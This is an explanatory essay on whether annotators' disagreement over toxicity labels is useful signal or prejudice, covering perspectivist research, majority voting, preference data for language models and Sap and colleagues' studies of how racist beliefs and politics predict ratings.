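# Annotator Disagreement on Toxicity Labels: Legitimate Signal or Prejudice?

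## What is a toxicity label, and what does it mean to keep disagreement about it?

A toxicity label is an annotator's judgment that a text is toxic, offensive or hateful. An annotator is a person who labels or rates texts for a dataset, often an online crowd worker. Website operators filter comments with software trained on these labels. AI companies use similar judgments to steer language models, the systems behind chatbots, away from abusive output.

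Annotators often disagree about whether a text is toxic. For a long time, researchers usually treated this disagreement as noise and settled it by a vote. Some language technology researchers now argue that the disagreement is information and that datasets should keep it, partly because a vote can override the people whom toxic texts attack. Other studies have found that annotators' racial and political attitudes correlate with their ratings, so some of the disagreement these researchers want to keep may be prejudice against those same people.

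### How a dataset gets its labels

Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues (2024), in *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing*, list six basic steps in making a labelled dataset. The makers choose the texts, define what they are looking for, and write a labelling scheme with guidelines. Several annotators then label each text, the makers measure how far the annotators agree, and finally they aggregate the labels into one, usually by majority vote or averaging. Frenda and colleagues point out that measuring agreement and aggregating both assume that each text has a single identifiable meaning, which many texts do not have.

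One of the best-known collections of labeled comments comes from Civil Comments, a platform that hosted reader comments for news sites until it closed in 2017. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw, a Google unit, released nearly 2 million of these comments with labels from crowd workers in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019). They wanted a test set that would show where toxicity classifiers treat mentions of particular groups unfairly. They called toxicity "inherently complex and subjective" and conceded that their metrics assume the labels are reliable, which is not guaranteed.

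Annotators for the Civil Comments dataset were told to "Rate the toxicity of the comment". According to *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023), ten annotators saw each comment, though some comments were seen by more than a hundred. The dataset stores the fraction who answered "toxic", so four out of ten becomes 0.4. Many users want a yes-or-no label, though. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023), a study of how classifier errors distort statistics, converts the fractions for 448,000 comments into the majority view. A comment scored 0.4 then gets the same "not toxic" label as one that no annotator called toxic.

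For *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), Goyal, Rosen and colleagues had 25,500 of these comments relabelled. A contractor recruited English-speaking annotators in the United States aged 18 to 35, and candidates had to score at least 75% on 50 screening questions. Screening for right answers narrows the range of opinion, although the researchers left out ambiguous cases about the groups under study. Each comment went to five annotators who identified as African American, five who identified as LGBTQ and five who identified as neither, for a total of 382,500 ratings. Annotators chose "very toxic", "toxic", "unsure" or "not toxic". The researchers counted a comment as toxic if it was rude, unreasonable or lacking in respect and would probably drive people out of the conversation. A separate question covered identity attacks, defined as "negative or hateful comments targeting someone because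 of their identity".

Those two questions are about different things. Whether a comment drives people out of a discussion depends on the people in it: that is offence, a reader's reaction. Whether it attacks someone for their identity is a claim about the text, and that is hate. The amount of disagreement differed too. The average of the African American annotators and the average of the comparison group lay a full point or more apart on 12.4% of comments for toxicity, on 5.7% for identity attacks and on 0.5% for threats. (The toxicity scale had four points and the others three, so part of that difference comes from the ruler.)

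Some projects ask about several qualities in one question. For a 2022 dataset that *Personas with Attitudes* (2024) reuses, Sap and colleagues asked annotators, "How toxic/hateful/disrespectful or offensive does this post seem to you?" Two annotators can give different ratings without disagreeing about the post, since one may be rating how hateful it is and the other how disrespectful.

### Ten annotators and one post

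In a hypothetical case, ten annotators read the same post demeaning Black doctors, and each rates its toxicity from 1 (not at all toxic) to 5 (very toxic), using their own judgment rather than a rulebook.

| Annotators (invented) | Ratings | Distance from the mean of 2.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two Black annotators | 5, 5 | +2.4 each |
| Five others | 4, 3, 2, 2, 2 | +1.4, +0.4, then −0.6 each |
| Three who hold prejudiced views of Black people | 1, 1, 1 | −1.6 each |

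If a rating of 3 or more counts as toxic, four annotators find the post toxic and six do not, so the majority label is "not toxic". Without the three prejudiced annotators, the majority label is "toxic", by four to three.

The label depends on the rule for combining ratings as well as on the annotators. *Personas with Attitudes* counts a post as toxic when its average rating on a five-point scale exceeds 2.5, so the panel's average of 2.6 narrowly makes the invented post toxic. *Toxic Language Detection in Social Media for Brazilian Portuguese* (2020) considers labeling a post toxic when all annotators object, when most do, or when at least one does. It chooses the last rule, on the ground that a post should be flagged if it makes anyone uncomfortable. With or without the prejudiced annotators, the invented post is non-toxic if all must object and toxic if one objection is enough. Of these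 three rules, only the majority vote gives a different result when their three ratings are included.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) took human ratings of harm used to train language models and removed the annotators whose answers were highly inconsistent. The majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Because they selected for inconsistency and not for prejudice, the result doesn't show how common prejudiced ratings are. It does suggest that majority verdicts on harm are often close enough to depend on who is on the panel.

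### Perspectivism and human label variation

Engineers call a dataset with one settled label per item a gold standard. Perspectivism, a reaction against this practice, is the view that annotators' differing labels should be kept in the data and used. Cabitza, Campagner and Basile set out the programme in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (2023). They argue against the majority-vote gold standard and two beliefs that support it, that every input has one correct interpretation and that disagreement is bad. Part of their evidence comes from medicine, where one might expect there to be a correct answer. When 13 experts read 427 radiological images, none agreed with the majority in more than 89% of cases.

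The proposal has a weak and a strong version. Weak perspectivism means collecting many labels per text, and perhaps reducing them to one afterwards. A weak perspectivist could recruit the ten annotators, take the vote and record "not toxic". Strong perspectivism means keeping the labels through training and evaluation. One way is to repeat the text in the training data once for each rating. Another is to use a soft label, the distribution of the ratings, which for the invented post is 30% ones, 30% twos, 10% threes, 10% fours and 20% fives. A classifier with that target is trained to predict the spread of ratings instead of a single verdict.

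Cabitza and colleagues acknowledge that their approach requires paying more annotators, fits poorly with standard learning methods, and makes testing harder because there is no single right answer to test against. They count as benefits that it does not ratify the majority's opinion and that it gives a voice to the few who see things differently. In the invented panel, those few include the two Black annotators but also the larger group of three prejudiced annotators. Their definition of perspectivism does not settle how to detect discrimination that groups of annotators bring into the data, which they name as a subject for further research, or how to separate subjectivity from error, which they call an open problem.

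*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) introduces a related concept, human label variation, which is plausible variation in annotation that does not come from error or carelessness. Plank prefers "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all hold. She objects to assuming that every item has one true label. A majority vote makes sense for "Does this image contain a bird?", where people largely agree, but in her view it often makes no sense for "Is this comment toxic?".

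Human label variation excludes errors such as slips of attention, which are common. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, cite a finding that annotators answer inconsistently about 25% of the time across four language tasks. The three 1s are not slips, because those annotators read the post, understood it and answered honestly, which fits Plank's presumption that people usually give their best judgment. Their labels therefore look like human label variation, unless one denies that they are plausible readings of the post. That judgment depends heavily on what "plausible" means, and Plank herself calls for more theory on what separates an error from a hard case.

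The field has since put more effort into modelling disagreement than into distinguishing its kinds. Xu and Jurgens reviewed more than 110 works and found that research has moved from predicting the consensus label towards predicting the labels of individual annotators and groups, and whole distributions of labels. They also found that most fairness evaluations report gaps between annotator groups without any standard for what would be fair. They consider whose perspectives to preserve still an open question.

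### Two meanings of "bias"

*The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) argues that a common defence of aggregation, that it removes biased annotators, confuses two meanings of "bias". Statistical bias is systematic distance from a reference value, such as the group mean. Prejudice is a hostile or demeaning attitude to people because of the group they belong to. If the mean is treated as the truth, an annotator whose labels are consistently far from it is statistically biased by definition, but not necessarily prejudiced. The annotator may belong to the community the text is about and know more about it than the others do, in which case the mean itself may reflect prejudice.

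The invented panel fits this description well. The Black annotators are 2.4 points from the mean and the prejudiced annotators only 1.6, so a quality filter that removes the annotators furthest from the mean would remove the Black annotators first. The remaining eight would have a mean of 2.0 and would vote six to two for "not toxic". The Black annotators are so far from the mean partly because the three 1s pull it down. Without those 1s, the mean would be about 3.3, and the two 5s would be 1.7 above it.

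Practitioners make roughly this mistake, if the interviews by Kapania and colleagues (2023) that Fleisig and colleagues cite are representative. The people interviewed could not tell minority opinions from noise. Fleisig and colleagues recommend other filters, such as checking whether annotators agree with their own earlier answers. This check protects the two 5s, but it protects the three 1s equally well, since a prejudiced annotator can be perfectly consistent. Excluding the 1s would take a limit on acceptable disagreement. For example, a painting of a bird can reasonably be labeled "painting" or "bird" but not "cat". The corresponding limit for toxicity often goes unstated, and Fleisig and colleagues observe that such limits typically stay implicit, in perspectivist work as elsewhere.

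### How a rating reaches a language model

The same problem arises when the product is a chatbot instead of a comment filter. A preference pipeline is the whole process from recruiting annotators to training a language model. OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early forerunner of today's chatbots, is an example. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors based on a screening test. The contractors wrote examples of good responses, which the language model learned to imitate. They also ranked different responses to the same prompt from better to worse, and such rankings are called preference data.

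The researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a separate model that predicts, as a single number, how much the annotators would like a response. The language model then produced new responses, the reward model scored them in place of the annotators, and the training procedure adjusted the language model to raise its scores. *InstructGPT* is old by now, but *Hidden Consensus* (2026) still describes the standard pipeline as comparisons, a reward model fitted to pooled judgments, and optimisation against that model's score.

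Suppose, in another invented example, that a user asks for a joke about doctors. One response makes fun of their handwriting, and the other repeats the demeaning claim about Black doctors. The annotators only have to say which response is better, not whether either is toxic. An annotator who finds the claim offensive will pick the handwriting joke, but one who finds it harmless, or enjoys it, may well pick the other. If enough annotators prefer the demeaning joke, the reward model learns to score such jokes higher, and the language model produces more of them, even in reply to prompts that no annotator saw.

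Pooling annotators' answers hides their disagreement, as the vote did for the comments. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, explains that the standard preference model treats all annotators as if they shared one underlying mechanism of preference, so it makes no difference who gave which answer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the data can carry annotators' biases and unresolved disagreement about norms into training. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure fitted the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves, rather than to human values in general.

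Developers can also train models directly on toxicity ratings. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate language-model responses on a five-point scale for toxicity and four other qualities. Annotators' ratings differed on 85.3% of the responses, though even a 4 against a 5 counts as a difference. The researchers then trained further models on the toxicity and emotional-awareness ratings, and how they handled disagreement changed how the finished models behaved. Toxicity fell roughly 53% more in models trained on every toxicity rating than in models trained on the majority vote, though some of that gap may be due to the majority-vote dataset being smaller, with at most one label per response.

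The people who run the pipeline have to decide whether the three 1s should count when a language model learns from the panel, but a real dataset doesn't mark those ratings as prejudiced. It contains only ten numbers and perhaps a few facts about the annotators. Keeping all ten ratings preserves the two 5s that a vote would discard, but it also preserves the three 1s. To exclude the 1s, the people who run the pipeline need a way to recognise prejudiced ratings and a reason for not counting them that wouldn't apply just as well to any other unpopular opinion.

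## Why keep minority ratings instead of taking the majority's?

Whether the three prejudiced ratings belong in the data depends partly on why researchers want to keep ratings that a majority vote would discard. They give four reasons: disagreement carries information about the text; a majority vote overrides the people whom toxic texts attack, who are usually a minority of annotators; a single label hides how close the vote was; and diversity of judgment is valuable in itself. These reasons often appear together, but they rest on different evidence and don't all justify keeping the same ratings.

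### Disagreement as information about the text

Careful readers disagree about some texts because of the wording. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) gives an example from a task that researchers once considered objective, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In it, 100 annotators judged whether the claim that advances in electronics come in waves follows from the claim that technological advances generally do. Of these annotators, 82 answered that it follows, 17 that it neither follows nor conflicts, and one that it conflicts. They differed over how "electronics" relates to "technological advances", an ambiguity that the majority label alone wouldn't reveal.

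Missing context can also divide annotators. Fleisig and colleagues report that annotators change their judgments of hate speech when they learn the probable race or dialect of a post's author. Judgments also depend on the purpose of the task. Annotators are less willing to say that an outfit breaks a dress code than to say that it has the features the code forbids. So two annotators with the same values can disagree about a post because they imagine different authors or different consequences. That kind of disagreement mostly reflects the task, and the best response may be to supply the context and ask again.

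A dataset of Arabic comments allows a more direct test of how much disagreement comes from the text. For *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect labelled every comment in that dialect as sexist or not. The guidelines defined sexism as demeaning women, discriminating against them, reinforcing stereotypes about them or justifying harm to them, so the annotators were judging something closer to hate than to offence. They disagreed on 34.1% of the comments.

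If the wording causes the splits, a model should be able to identify contested comments from their text. Bazaid and Zubiaga's models had only slight success at this. Given one contested and one unanimous comment, the best model would rank the contested one higher about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 59% for a simple baseline that used only which words occurred in the same comments.

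Some of the remaining disagreement probably comes from the annotators. The three Moroccan annotators labeled different shares of the comments sexist, ranging from 33% to 55%. They don't seem to have been careless, since all nine annotators in the study got at least 95% of the clear-cut control comments right. Bazaid and Zubiaga suggest that they may have had different thresholds for calling a comment sexist.

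A dissenting rating contains information about both the text and the person who rated it. So does a prejudiced rating, though a researcher may learn more from it about the annotator than about the post. That is a reason to record the rating, but not necessarily to train a model on it.

### Targeted groups among the annotators

Small panels rarely include many members of any one group. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) note in *DICES Dataset* that most annotation tasks use three to five annotators per item. If one annotator in ten belongs to the group a text attacks, and three annotators are drawn at random, 73% of texts get nobody from that group, and the group has a majority on fewer than 3%. With five annotators, those figures fall to 59% and less than 1%. A larger panel is therefore more likely to include someone from the group, but the group is less likely to decide the label.

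Keeping minority ratings matters only if targeted groups judge differently from everyone else. In *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?*, Waseem (2016) found systematic disagreement about hate speech between feminist and anti-racist activists and crowd workers, with the crowd workers more likely to call a tweet hate speech. Activists aren't necessarily members of the targeted group, though, so the comparison is better evidence about knowledge than about identity. In *Reconsidering Annotator Disagreement about Racist Language*, Larimore and colleagues (2021) found that white and non-white annotators gave significantly different ratings to tweets on certain racially charged topics.

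Neither comparison measured what happens to such differences under a majority vote, but Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021) did in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, using eight yes-or-no tasks from three datasets. They scored each annotator's agreement with the majority label on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On the task of judging whether a text expressed disgust, 27 of the 82 annotators scored below 0.3. Some of them may have been careless, so the researchers also compared social groups, in a dataset with 1,481 annotators. White annotators averaged 0.42 and Black annotators 0.37, a statistically significant difference. The researchers found no significant difference between men and women, or between conservatives, moderates and liberals.

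Fleisig and colleagues cite this result as evidence that aggregated judgments agree disproportionately with white annotators. It is weak evidence about toxicity, because the annotators in the group comparison were rating whether texts were positive or negative. The gap of 0.05 is only about a fifth of the standard deviation within each group. The reported test also implies about 2,390 data points, more than the dataset has annotators, and the paper doesn't explain why. One of the other two datasets concerned hate speech, but it had only 18 annotators, too few to compare groups. The differences that Goyal and colleagues found between African American annotators and their comparison group are more directly relevant to the question.

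Even a clear gap between group averages doesn't mean that everyone in a group shares one view. PsyPost's *Is psychology getting race wrong?* describes an experiment in which participants rated tweets for racism from 1 to 9, several times over, so that the researcher, Martinez, could check their consistency. White participants rated anti-immigrant tweets as less racist, on average, than Black or Latino participants did. But Martinez also measured agreement within each racial category, and the article's main conclusion is that these categories may not predict shared views. If so, one Black annotator on a panel of five can't represent Black readers in general, and people building a dataset need many annotators from a group to learn what its members think.

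The DICES dataset comes close to providing them. Aroyo and colleagues took conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. For the more balanced part of the dataset, they recruited 123 annotators in the United States, aiming for equal numbers across combinations of age group and race. Every annotator judged all 350 conversations on 16 criteria, including whether the chatbot had incited hatred against a person or group. The researchers removed 19 annotators for poor work, leaving 104, including 23 Black, 22 Latino and 25 white annotators. The other part of the dataset has 990 conversations and 173 annotators from the United States and India, each of whom saw only some of the conversations.

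With that many ratings, researchers can measure agreement within each group, but which group agrees most depends on the measure. Latino annotators had the highest agreement on a standard reliability score, while White annotators had the highest when the researchers counted how many people in each group chose its most popular answer.

Even with balanced recruitment, a majority vote can override a targeted group. The 23 Black annotators make up 22% of the pool, and the other 81 could outvote them on every conversation. To protect their judgment, a developer has to keep their labels separate, and can then compare them with everyone else's or train a model to predict the targeted group's ratings.

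Fleisig and colleagues argue that it matters which group a majority vote overrides, because people are not equally well informed about every task and don't bear the same consequences when a model gets it wrong. They also argue that lived experience can be a form of expertise, just as medical training is for a project that needs medical knowledge. This is a good case for giving extra weight to Black annotators on a post about Black doctors. It rests on their knowledge and the harm the post may do them, not on their being in the minority. The case is weaker for posts that have nothing to do with them.

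### How close the vote was

Courts often decide by majority but also record dissenting opinions. Xu and colleagues suggest this as a model for AI systems that have to give a single answer. A website must remove a comment or leave it up, but its dataset can still show whether the annotators were unanimous.

Datasets differ in how much detail they include about annotators' disagreement. Prabhakaran and colleagues distinguish four levels. Most datasets contain only the final label. Others, such as the Civil Comments data, give the share of annotators who chose each label. A few give each annotator's labels, either anonymously or with details such as race and age. Vote shares show whether a case was close, but not which annotators were in the minority. A soft label has the same limit. In the invented panel, it preserves the two 5s but doesn't show that both came from Black annotators.

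A majority label can hide one annotator's judgement that a comment is sexist. Bazaid and Zubiaga examined 245 Arabic comments that their strongest models had misclassified and found 19 that made derogatory generalisations about women but had a majority label of "not sexist". In 14 of those 19 cases, one of the three annotators had called the comment sexist. Each panel had two men and one woman, so the men could always outvote the woman. However, we can't tell from the count of 14 whether the dissenter was the woman. The count also comes from a sample of model errors that one person sorted into categories, so it can't show how often this happens across the dataset.

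Keeping the votes also changes what counts as a model's mistake. The models that Bazaid and Zubiaga trained on majority labels, along with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, were marked wrong on 30–45% of the contested comments and 9–23% of the unanimous ones. On a contested comment, one annotator in three also disagrees with the majority label, so many of these "errors" match a real annotator's label. GPT-5.6 Terra labeled more than half of the comments with a single "sexist" vote as sexist, and the usual scoring counts all of those answers as wrong.

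Annotator disagreement doesn't account for all of the model's errors. The model wrongly flagged 35 comments that gave women religious advice or rules about modesty and that the trained models got right. All three annotators had called 23 of these not sexist. With only the majority label, an evaluator couldn't tell those 23 errors from the ones where an annotator had agreed with the model.

Preference data has a similar problem. Xu and colleagues cite research by Zhang and colleagues (2025), who found disagreement in more than 30% of the examples in two preference datasets and attributed fewer than a quarter of those cases to pure error. If a dataset gives only the winning response, a reward model can't learn how narrowly annotators preferred it. Xu and colleagues report that language models then receive as much reward for a decisive answer where annotators were divided as where they agreed.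 HelpSteer2, one of the two datasets, originally included only the average of five annotators' ratings, but its makers later released the individual ones.

Training on the split votes is harder to defend than publishing them. Bazaid and Zubiaga compared models trained on soft labels with models trained only on majority labels. Soft labels brought predictions closer to the annotators' votes on contested comments in seven of eight comparisons, but moved them further away on unanimous comments in six of eight. The researchers think the models mostly became less certain about everything. The soft labels are also rough, because with only three annotators, one changed vote can make a unanimous comment contested.

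Annotators can also split because some of them are prejudiced. Suppose that seven of ten annotators call a post toxic and the other three disagree only because they share the contempt it expresses for Black people. The soft label of 70% toxic accurately describes the panel's vote, but a classifier that learns from it will treat the post as a fairly doubtful case even though nothing in the post is unclear.

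### Disagreement as an end in itself

All the reasons so far depend on the ratings being useful for something, such as understanding a text or protecting a group. Xu and colleagues argue that researchers should preserve human label variation as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck*), and not only to improve their models, because the variation embodies the pluralism of human values. They accept that this will require more money and computing power.

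Much of their argument concerns how the role of language models has changed. Earlier systems did narrow tasks such as finding documents, while people now ask chatbots for practical advice. Some studies suggest that chatbots can also influence users' political beliefs. Yet the major public preference datasets either use one annotator per item or combine several annotators' ratings into a consensus.

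These are good reasons for wanting a wide range of people in the data, but they concern consequences. If pluralism matters because chatbots influence so many people, then the value of keeping an opinion depends on how a model that has learned it affects those people. Xu and colleagues offer little separate argument that differences of opinion are valuable in themselves, and their examples make the claim easier to accept because keeping both opinions harms no one. In one, two annotators prefer different answers about whether a language model would need a body to be sentient. In the other, they disagree about how to present recipes for blue cocktails. Keeping a preference for jokes that demean Black doctors is not obviously harmless.

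Xu and colleagues' definition doesn't settle such cases. It restricts human label variation to "legitimate disagreement", which they contrast with error rather than prejudice. They define errors as labels that annotators assign for invalid reasons, such as sloppiness, misread instructions or a faulty interface, so the three 1s on the invented panel again don't count as errors. Prejudice is arguably an invalid reason too, but they don't say so, and they give no test for legitimacy. In an appendix, they acknowledge that even separating variation from sloppiness remains difficult, and that asking annotators to explain their labels helps but does not fully solve the problem.

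They also recommend recruiting annotators as a good survey recruits respondents, so that the pool reflects the population the system will serve. Such a pool would include more members of targeted groups than many crowdwork platforms supply, and roughly the same proportion of prejudiced people as that population.

Aroyo and colleagues face a similar difficulty with DICES. They describe differences between annotators as diversity instead of bias because they don't want to assume that bias should be removed by default. They removed annotators who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. Like a test of self-consistency, these checks catch carelessness but not prejudice. The second would also remove someone who sincerely found all 350 conversations safe.

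In the seven-to-three vote, the prejudiced annotators are the minority, so a rule that protects every minority rating would protect theirs. The case for listening to targeted groups doesn't apply to them, because the post doesn't attack them and their contempt for Black people gives them no special knowledge of the harm the post does. Their ratings carry some information, and an honest record of the vote would include them, but a rating can be kept in a dataset without influencing a model. Only the claim that diversity is valuable in itself might give their ratings equal standing, but that claim covers only legitimate disagreement, and Xu and colleagues do not explain how to recognise it.

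## How far do annotators' racial and political attitudes predict their ratings?

To find out whether real annotators resemble the three prejudiced ones on the invented panel, researchers need to know people's attitudes as well as their ratings, but most toxicity datasets don't record attitudes. For *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked annotators in the United States to rate how toxic certain posts were and to answer questions about race, politics and free speech.

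### Fifteen posts and 641 annotators

For their first study, Sap and colleagues recruited 641 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online jobs for pay. About 85% were white and 13% Black, while 59% were liberal and 29% conservative. Everyone rated the same 15 posts. Five expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in African American English (a family of dialects common among Black Americans, though not limited to them), and five contained swearwords but attacked no group. One of the anti-Black posts, "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference", could have come from the invented panel. Another asked why there was no white history month.

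Annotators rated how toxic or offensive each post seemed to them, how toxic or offensive it could seem to anyone, and how racist it was. The researchers averaged the first two ratings into one offensiveness score because they were so similar. They did not define toxicity or racism because they wanted annotators' own perceptions.

After rating the posts, annotators answered questions on seven attitudes. For the scale that Sap and colleagues call racist beliefs, they rated their agreement from 1 to 5 with five statements from John McConahay's 1986 Modern Racism Scale, such as "Discrimination against racial minorities is no longer a problem in the United States". Whether agreement is prejudice or a political opinion is a separate question. The other scales covered support for the freedom to say offensive things, belief that hate speech does harm, attachment to tradition, strictness about correct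 English, empathy and altruism.

Two statistics summarise the results. The correlation r runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no straight-line relationship between an attitude and the ratings. The square of r is the share of the variation in ratings that a straight-line prediction from the attitude would account for. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' average ratings divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals' ratings spread around the average. The table shows the results for the anti-Black posts, where a negative r means that annotators who scored higher on the attitude found the posts less offensive or less racist.

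| Annotator characteristic | Offensiveness ratings | Racism ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Racist beliefs | r = −0.51 | r = −0.57 |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | r = 0.45 | r = 0.53 |
| Support for free offensive speech | r = −0.39 | r = −0.47 |
| Altruism | r = 0.38 | r = 0.44 |
| Conservative politics | r = −0.37 | r = −0.44 |
| Empathy | r = 0.29 | r = 0.29 |
| Attachment to tradition | r = −0.21 | r = −0.24 |
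| Strictness about English | r = −0.15 | r = −0.17 |
| Women compared with men | d = 0.32 | d = 0.34 |
| Black compared with white annotators | d = 0.30 | not significant |

Racist beliefs were the strongest predictor. Their correlation with offensiveness ratings was −0.51, so they account for about 26% of the variation in those ratings (the square of the correlation). By the same calculation, they account for about 33% of the variation in racism ratings. Conservatism accounts for 14% and 19%, respectively. These are large shares for a single questionnaire, but most of the variation between annotators remains unexplained.

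The average offensiveness rating was about 3.6 out of 5, and the published figures imply a standard deviation of a little under 0.9. The correlation therefore predicts an average rating of about 2.7 from an annotator whose racist-beliefs score was two standard deviations above average. That is clearly lower than other people's ratings but far from the 1s on the invented panel, although an annotator who averages 2.7 over five posts could still have rated one of them 1.

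The annotators' race mattered much less. Black annotators gave the anti-Black posts an average offensiveness rating of 3.85, and white annotators gave them 3.59. At that difference (d = 0.30), a randomly chosen Black annotator would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen white annotator about 58% of the time, assuming normal distributions. Race accounted for only about 1% of the variation in ratings in this sample, partly because the sample had few Black annotators. Race and racist beliefs were only weakly correlated (−0.19), so recruiting a racially balanced panel gives a developer little control over the panel's attitudes.

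The attitudes overlap, so it is hard to tell which of them matters. Racist-beliefs scores correlated at 0.70 with conservatism and at −0.71 with the belief that hate speech does harm. Sap and colleagues report each association separately. A rough calculation from their published correlations suggests that, among annotators with equal racist-beliefs scores, the correlation between conservatism and offensiveness ratings would shrink from −0.37 to about −0.02. The correlation between racist beliefs and offensiveness ratings would shrink much less among annotators with the same politics, from −0.51 to about −0.38.

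On these figures, conservatives who rejected the statements in the racism questionnaire rated the anti-Black posts much as liberals with the same scores did. The calculation is crude, because the published correlations may not all come from the same annotators. The questionnaire's five questions about race also probably measure an attitude more precisely than self-reported political leaning does, which would make the questionnaire look like a stronger predictor by comparison.

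Two features of the study may also inflate the correlation. One of the five anti-Black posts plays down racism by comparing it to the past treatment of Italians, and one of the five statements in the questionnaire denies that discrimination is still a problem. Annotators who accept the statement will probably sympathise with the post and so be less likely to call it racist. The attitude questions came after the ratings, so some annotators may have chosen answers that fitted the ratings they had just given.

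Other features may have the opposite effect. People who hold racist views don't always admit to them, and most annotators scored near the bottom of the racist-beliefs scale, so the researchers could observe few people with strongly racist views. Because they compared annotators without trying to change anyone's attitudes, they can't say the attitudes caused the ratings.

### A study closer to an ordinary dataset

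In Sap and colleagues' first study, 641 people rated the same 15 posts. Their second study imitated the arrangement developers more commonly use, in which a small number of annotators share a larger collection. They gave 571 posts to 173 annotators, with each post going to two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators. After they removed the work of people who failed an attention check, 3,171 ratings remained. Of the posts, 113 were anti-Black, or about four anti-Black posts per annotator.

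In this study, annotators who scored higher on racist beliefs tended to rate anti-Black posts as less offensive (β = −0.13) and less racist (β = −0.19). Both associations were statistically significant. Here β is the predicted change in a rating when the attitude score rises by one unit, from a regression model that allowed some annotators to give generally higher ratings than others. Annotators' politics and race did not significantly predict either rating.

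These coefficients are on a different scale from the correlations of −0.51 and −0.57, which look much larger. Sap and colleagues don't state that they standardised the scores before fitting the model. If they kept the attitude scores and ratings on their original five-point scales, going from the lowest to the highest racist-beliefs score would lower the predicted offensiveness rating by about half a point and the racism rating by about three quarters of a point. If they did standardise, racist beliefs would explain only about 2% to 3% of the variation in ratings.

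Even on a common scale, one would expect a weaker relationship in the second study. In the first, the researchers correlated attitudes with each annotator's average rating over five posts, and averaging cancels out some of a person's idiosyncratic reactions. Suppose one annotator's ratings of any two posts correlate at 0.3 (an invented figure). A correlation of −0.51 with the averages would then correspond to about −0.34 with single ratings. Annotators in the second study also saw different posts, and because some posts were worse than others, their ratings varied in ways that no attitude could explain. The researchers also replaced each attitude scale with a single question in the second study, which measures the attitude less reliably.

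The second study is more useful to someone building a dataset. Even a developer who knew every annotator's racist-beliefs score could not use it to predict individual ratings well. The score would better predict an annotator's average rating over many posts, but in ordinary datasets an annotator may see only a few posts about any one group.

### Dialect and swearwords

Their ratings of the other posts suggest that conservatives and people with racist beliefs are not simply harder to offend. If they were, they would give lower ratings to everything.

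The African American English posts in the first study were harmless remarks about topics such as Jordan trainers, a home studio and cutting people off. Annotators with higher racist-beliefs scores rated these posts as slightly more racist, but the correlation of 0.09 accounts for less than 1% of the variation in those ratings. The correlation between conservatism and racism ratings was 0.08 and narrowly missed significance. No attitude predicted how offensive annotators found the posts. White and Black annotators also did not differ significantly in their offensiveness ratings (d = 0.14), although Sap and colleagues had expected white annotators to give higher ones.

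The pattern was clearer in the second study, which used 270 posts in African American English, some with swearwords or slurs. Conservative annotators rated these posts as more offensive (β = 0.14) and more racist (β = 0.21). Annotators who supported the freedom to use offensive speech also rated them as more racist (β = 0.22). The ratings of Black and white annotators again did not differ significantly.

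Sap and colleagues suggest that annotators associate the dialect with Black people, and that some then treat any sign of race as racist. Another possible reason is that some of the posts contained a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed for use among themselves. Conservatives rated those posts as considerably more racist (β = 0.47), but an annotator who knows the word only as an insult could rate them that way without being hostile to Black people. The researchers chose the dialect posts with software that recognises typical words, so the posts may not represent the dialect well.

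Swearing without slurs also offended conservatives more (r = 0.17 in the first study), and the correlation with attachment to tradition was stronger (r = 0.25). So conservatives were more tolerant of anti-Black posts but less tolerant of swearing. A developer couldn't correct for this by adding a constant to conservatives' ratings, because the ratings would need to go up for some kinds of post and down for others.

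### The Perspective API pilot

Sap and colleagues also tested whether a working classifier's scores reflect these attitudes. In October 2021 they obtained scores for the 571 posts from Perspective API, Jigsaw's free online service for scoring the toxicity of text. For each attitude, they then divided annotators into those above and below the average and checked which group's ratings the scores matched better.

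For anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores correlated more strongly with the racism ratings of annotators high in racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of annotators low in them (0.17). The difference narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056).

The result is weaker than the p-value suggests. In what they fairly call a pilot study, Sap and colleagues made 20 comparisons for anti-Black posts, covering ten annotator characteristics and two kinds of rating. At the 10% threshold they used there, chance alone would produce about two significant results, and they found one. They also concluded that Perspective underestimates the toxicity of anti-Black posts much as annotators with racist beliefs do. A correlation can't show that, because it measures how similarly two sets of scores order the posts, not how high the scores are.

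Jigsaw will run Perspective API until December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, so nobody will be able to repeat this test on the live service after that. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access in February. Anyone who repeated the test now would already be testing a different model. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the service, and they point out that Jigsaw retrained it without announcing every change. They cite an earlier check in which a newer version moved about 10,000 prompts in a test set from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 from non-toxic to toxic.

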